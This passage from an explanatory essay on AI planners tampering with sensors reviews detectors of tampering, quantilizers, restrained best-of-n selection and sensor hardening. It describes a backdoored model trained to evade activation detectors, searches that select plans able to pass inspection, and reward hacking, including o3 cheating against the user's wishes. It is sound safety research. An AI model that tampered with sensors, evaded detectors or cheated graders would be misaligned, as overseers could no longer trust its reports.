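ARC acknowledges the fourth objection and has no solution yet. Roger and colleagues raise the same difficulty for their probe, which looks for evidence of tampering but doesn't identify who did it. They add that some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when the attempt fails.

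### Can a detector always tell two causes apart?

These methods all work only if tampering differs from honest success in a way that a detector can find in a reasonable time. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center considers the conjecture that an efficient procedure can tell apart any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms. Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some precise version of this conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

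He knew of no counterexample, which would be a function that gives the same output through two clearly distinct mechanisms, with no known efficient way to tell which one was responsible. But he took little comfort from this, because "distinct mechanisms" has no precise definition and it is hard to search for exceptions to a vague claim. The conjecture would also apply to every possible circuit, with consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and he thought any claim that broad was probably false.

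The nearest thing to a counterexample is the Fermat test, which Carmichael numbers pass even though they aren't prime. People knew this test long before they found better ones in the 1970s, and Christiano sees no obvious way to turn it into a better one automatically. Similarly, training could produce a network that predicts what the cameras show without finding the more complicated calculation that would detect tampering.

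If the conjecture is false, other approaches also fail in cases where no efficient procedure can recognise tampering. Training can't teach a model to report such tampering, and studying the model's internals won't reveal it. However, a planner that tampers on purpose may have to represent the difference between tampering and honest work, even if the predictor doesn't, and this might make the tampering detectable.

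ARC is looking for methods that work in the worst case, so the 20% isn't a forecast of how often detectors will work in practice. Detectors could still work on most real networks, and Christiano says that an exotic exception might interest only theorists.

### When the search also selects for passing the inspection

Roger and colleagues tested their detectors on fixed examples that nobody had selected for evading detection. EleutherAI did the same with adversarial images. Its activation detector scored about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier and no better than chance on a robust one, and EleutherAI did not test whether an attacker could fool both the classifier and the detector. In use, an inspection can become part of the search, which then favors plans that pass it. The inspection's accuracy on fixed examples is then a much weaker guide to its accuracy on the plan that the owner will execute.

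The inspection described earlier lets through 3.8% of tampering plans and about 62% of honest ones. In the hard vault, an owner who inspects one plan that passed the sensors, and gives up if the inspection flags it, has a 3.8% chance of executing a tampering plan. An owner who keeps asking for another plan until one passes the inspection will execute a tampering plan 86% of the time, even though the inspection is equally accurate.

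Ranking plans by the detector's score can be even worse. Suppose a detector scores 999 of every 1,000 tampering plans below every honest plan, but scores the remaining one above every honest plan. Its AUROC is 0.999, and a test on a few hundred tampering plans would probably reveal no mistakes. Using it as a filter could lower the false share in the hard vault from 99% to 9%. But if the search collects 1,000 plans that pass every sensor and picks the one with the highest score, it will pick a tampering plan 63% of the time, and with 10,000 plans it will almost always do so.

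Training against a detector can induce mistakes in the detector instead of leaving them to chance. Keenan and colleagues started with a backdoor triggered by a simple tag, then trained a second model with the same backdoor to keep its activations looking normal when the tag was present. They trained it against only one kind of detector, which measures distance from trusted activations.

| Detector | AUROC on the ordinary backdoor | AUROC after training to evade |
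|---|---|---|
| Distance from trusted activations | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| A refined version of that distance | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Comparison with the nearest trusted cases | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| A network that tries to reconstruct the activations | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Random changes to the weights (Keenan and colleagues) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three of the detectors became less accurate even though the training hadn't targeted them. The new method kept its perfect score, but the training hadn't targeted it either, so we don't know how well it would do against a model trained to evade it.

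Training can also remove the examples that a detector learns from. Roger and colleagues' best probe learns from failed tampering, where the measurements disagree. Training a planner to produce good readings makes these failures rare, while successful tampering may remain. Roger and colleagues suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a separate planner to tamper in a safe environment. Those examples may still differ from the tampering that gets past a detector in use. To measure how often tampering gets past the detector, the owner would have to test plans that the search selected with the inspection in place, and check what happened to the diamond using a method that played no part in selecting them.

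## Lowering the odds: limited search and harder sensors

An owner who can't be sure of spotting a tampering plan can try to make the search less likely to choose one. Limiting the search makes it less likely to find rare plans, but doesn't change the ratio of $f$ to $g$. To lower that ratio, the owner has to make false agreement rarer among the plans the search draws from, or make honest success more common.

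### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* ranks the plans in the base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, whereas a maximizer picks the plan with the highest score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. If the base distribution describes what people would do, a quantilizer acts like a compromise between a person and a maximizer.

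Each plan in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely, and all the others become impossible, so no event's probability can rise by more than a factor of $1/q$. In the easier version of the vault, $f$ was $10^{-9}$ and $g$ was $10^{-6}$. With $q = 10^{-3}$, the quantilizer tampers at most once in a million tries, but it also protects the diamond at most once in 1,000. The rest of the time, it picks a plan that visibly fails.

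If the owner discards the failures and draws again until a plan passes, the quantilizer becomes a pass filter, and the chance of ending up with a tampering plan rises from one in a million to one in 1,000.

The owner could instead make $q$ smaller. To get an honest success half the time, the owner can set $q$ to at most $2g$, or two in a million, and at that value the limit on tampering is one in 2,000. In the hard vault, where $g$ is $10^{-11}$, the same calculation gives a limit above 100%, so it offers no protection. Keeping $q$ at $10^{-3}$ would hold tampering below one in a million, but honest success would stay below one in 100 million.

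Best-of-1,000 has the same 1,000-fold limit as the quantilizer, but its choice comes from the top thousandth only 63% of the time. The quantilizer always chooses from the top thousandth, which gives it the highest average score possible under that limit.

The limit applies to whole plans, so it can disappear if a planner quantilizes one step at a time. With $q = 0.1$ at each of ten steps, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of ten billion. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. An old objection to planners that only aim for a good enough score is that they might build a maximizer to reach it. Quantilizers partly answer this objection, because they can make that plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

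### How small to make $q$

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits a plan's true value into the score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. Suppose the hidden part can only reduce the value, and costs $k$ on average in the base distribution. A quantilizer can raise that cost at most $1/q$-fold, so the average value of its plans is at least

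$$(\text{average score in the top fraction } q) - \frac{k}{q}.$$

For example, suppose scores in the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the average hidden cost is 0.5:

| $q$ | Average score | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

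The best guarantee here comes from $q = 0.1$. Beyond that, the score has little room to rise, but the possible cost keeps growing.

The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can also add an unlimited amount of value. Large hidden benefits among low-scoring plans could then cancel large hidden costs among high-scoring ones, making the average look harmless. But a quantilizer would keep only the high-scoring plans and their costs. Carey proves that in this case no strategy has any guarantee except imitating the base distribution exactly.

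Carey also compared quantilizers with maximizers and plain imitators on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the base distribution. The maximizers all exploited the score. A car rewarded for being far to the right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish line, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better on the true objective than the maximizers in all three tasks.

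Quantilizers did less well against imitation. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer was much better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at driving and pinball. The pinball result was surprising because pinball was the only task where the hidden part could only be a cost, as the guarantee requires. But the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and Carey's were neural networks trained on a limited number of recordings. There were 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1% is only about four games.

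### Restraining best-of-n

True value often rises and then falls as $n$ grows, so an owner who uses best-of-$n$ would like to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm for this, HedgeTune, which takes a sample of outputs with both their proxy scores and their true scores and calculates where the peak is. It works for best-of-$n$ and for two variations on it:

- *Soft best-of-$n$* draws $n$ candidates and picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is its score. If three candidates score 1, 2 and 3 and $\lambda = 1$, it picks the best one 67% of the time and the worst one 9% of the time. A larger $\lambda$ favours the best one more.
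- *Best-of-Poisson* keeps the best of a random number of candidates, which is one plus a Poisson variable with mean $\mu$. The owner can adjust $\mu$ smoothly, unlike $n$. If scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score.

In experiments, HedgeTune found the peak for all three methods. But it requires true scores, which a vault's owner lacks. Even if the owner could check 10,000 plans by hand, a one-in-a-billion tampering plan would almost certainly not be among them, so the calculated peak would not account for tampering.

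*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes InferenceTimePessimism, a method that does not get worse as it draws more candidates. It penalizes the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average of $Q(x)/P(x)$ among selected plans, minus 1. Unlike the KL divergence, this doesn't take the logarithm of the ratio, so it rises sharply when a few plans become far more likely. The earlier model that tampers 10% of the time has a slightly lower KL divergence than best-of-16, but its chi-squared divergence is about 10 million, compared with about 7 for best-of-16.

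With this penalty, the best distribution changes each plan's probability by the factor

$$\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{s(x)-t}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $t$ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If scores run from 0 to 1, this factor is never more than $1 + 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$, no plan can become more than 101 times as likely, so this is another limit of the kind that quantilizers have.

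The method approximates this distribution by rejection sampling, which accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to the factor. Drawing more candidates brings the result closer to the same fixed distribution, whereas in best-of-$n$ it keeps selecting for higher scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' method did not fall. The owner still has to choose $\beta$, and a poor choice can make the method use the scores too little or too much.

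Sriraman and Block's proof that best-of-$n$ can be optimal doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns pairwise comparisons and not average true value.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can guarantee. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and have a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on ordinary plans. That sounds accurate, but the score could be exactly right on 9,999 plans in 10,000 and completely wrong on the last one. If honest success is rarer than that, the score could be wrong about every honest plan. In general, no method can guarantee an average value closer than

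$$\frac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

to that of an ideal rule, where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error and $C$ is the average of $Q(x)/P(x)$ for the ideal rule. For a rule that always picks a random honest success, $C$ is $1/g$. The unavoidable gap is then 0.025 if one plan in 100 succeeds honestly, and 0.25 if one in 10,000 does. Cleverer selection can't make up for a score that is unreliable on the rare plans the owner wants.

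### Hardening the sensors

Limiting the search leaves the sensors as easy to fool as before. Christiano suggests hardening them until tampering takes deliberate effort, so that even competent plans practically never do it by accident. The Alignment Research Center describes this as the first of two steps. The second is to show that a planner that is trying to tamper must be able to distinguish its tampering plans from honest ones, which might make the tampering detectable.

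Christiano sees the second step as the main obstacle, because a planner might, like the predictor, be unable to tell the two apart. But this isn't certain, and he can't easily turn the Fermat test into an example of such a planner.

The first step has an obstacle too, the plan that builds another agent to do the tampering. Suppose that in the hard vault, where $g$ is $10^{-11}$, two plans in a trillion build such an agent. Hardening makes every other kind of tampering rarer:

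| Other tampering | False share of passing plans |
|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | 99% |
| $10^{-11}$ | 55% |
| $10^{-13}$ | 17.4% |
| none | 16.7% |

The first two hundredfold improvements each help a lot, but even perfect hardening after that would hardly change the result. The owner would do better to look for agent-building in the plans' actions, as the Alignment Research Center suggests. In the third row, a check that caught 99% of agent-building plans and rejected no honest ones would cut the false share from 17.4% to about 1.2%.

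Christiano doesn't think the floor makes the approach hopeless. The second agent has to tamper deliberately, so its tampering should be detectable if deliberate tampering always is. He expects the approach to extend to outside agents if it works without them.

A more ambitious aim is to make tampering harder than the task itself. Developers could build many redundant sensors, use AI systems to search for weaknesses, and study how each sensor might fail. They would only need to judge afterwards whether a record of actions and observations could result from tampering, and they could reject anything suspicious.

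Christiano has two worries about relying on sensors that are hard to tamper with. In practice, a sensor's reading may be whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, so anyone who took control of the data centre could rewrite the evidence from every sensor. He also finds it frightening to rely only on the defenders' physical advantage to stop the most capable AI systems, which would tamper if they could.

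Hardening sensors gradually can also hide the danger. If developers fix each kind of tampering as they discover it, the only kinds left are those they haven't noticed or that aren't possible yet. The system may then work well for a long time before it fails abruptly and catastrophically.

### Starting from better plans

Changing the base distribution can improve $f$ and $g$ together. Random actions hardly ever protect the diamond, but plans from experienced guards might protect it much more often. Suppose the guards' plans stop the robber one time in 1,000 and tamper one time in 10 million. Tampering is 100 times as common as among random actions, since guards know how the sensors work. But only 0.01% of the passing plans are false, compared with 99% for random actions. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could stop the robber up to 10% of the time and would tamper at most once in 100,000 tries.

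This depends on knowing that guards rarely tamper. To show that they do so at most once in 10 million plans, the owner would need about 30 million recorded plans with no tampering. With 3,000 such recordings, the upper bound on the guards' tampering rate is 0.1%, and the quantilizer might tamper up to 10% of the time. Even a few bad examples can matter a great deal if training then rewards the readings. In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzle, a model trained on demonstrations that included 1.2% cheats ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles.

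The planner also has to stay close to what the demonstrators do. Carey proves that a strategy has no guarantee if it sometimes takes an action that the demonstrators never take, because the demonstrations provide no evidence about that action's hidden costs. Many methods that combine imitation with reward take such actions, since they maximize the sum of the score and a bonus for imitation. An owner who wants a defence that no guard would think of has to depart from the demonstrations and therefore loses the guarantee.

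### Must an agent search against an evaluation?

All of these remedies assume a system that searches for plans with high evaluations. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that this design is a mistake and that developers should not build agents whose goal is a high evaluation. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that can withstand a planner of similar intelligence.

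He illustrates this with two schoolchildren. One wants to work hard, and the other wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. At first, they behave alike. As they become more intelligent, the second child learns what sways his mother's judgment and starts looking for ways to exploit it, but the first has no reason to. The first child might still ask a friend to operate on his brain because he overestimates how much it would help him concentrate. But he isn't searching for plans that he will overestimate, and if he is sensible he will try to avoid them.

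If Turner is right, the relevant probability for an agent like the first child is how often it happens to think of a mistaken plan that seems good to it. That could be far lower than the rate for a planner that searches for its evaluator's worst errors.

The Alignment Research Center doubts that developers can avoid the problem this way. If searching against a predictive model is an effective way to make decisions, training may produce a network that does so internally, even if nobody designed it to. Developers who avoided such a search might also build less capable systems than those who used it.

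Critics have also questioned whether the two kinds of agent differ. The diamond-seeking agent that Turner sketches repeatedly proposes changes to its plan and keeps those it predicts will lead to more diamonds, which looks like a search against an evaluation. Turner answers that the agents differ partly in which plans come to mind. An agent that learned to make diamonds will tend to think of ways to make them, while one that learned to get high evaluations will tend to think of ways to influence the evaluator.

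This answer relies heavily on training, which also depends on sensors. If a trainer rewards an agent for holding a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, the agent may learn to seek pictures of diamonds. Even accurate rewards can teach the wrong goal. OpenAI cites an agent that trained on game levels where the coin was always at the right end, and learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for models that learn to pursue whatever their grader rewards, which is the goal of Turner's second child.

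We can't tell the two children apart by their good behaviour in training, because both do what earns a high evaluation. Cheating is more informative, especially when a model cheats despite knowing that the user doesn't want it to, as o3 did. The second child would do this, but so might a model without that child's goal that had picked up a habit of cheating because training rewarded it.
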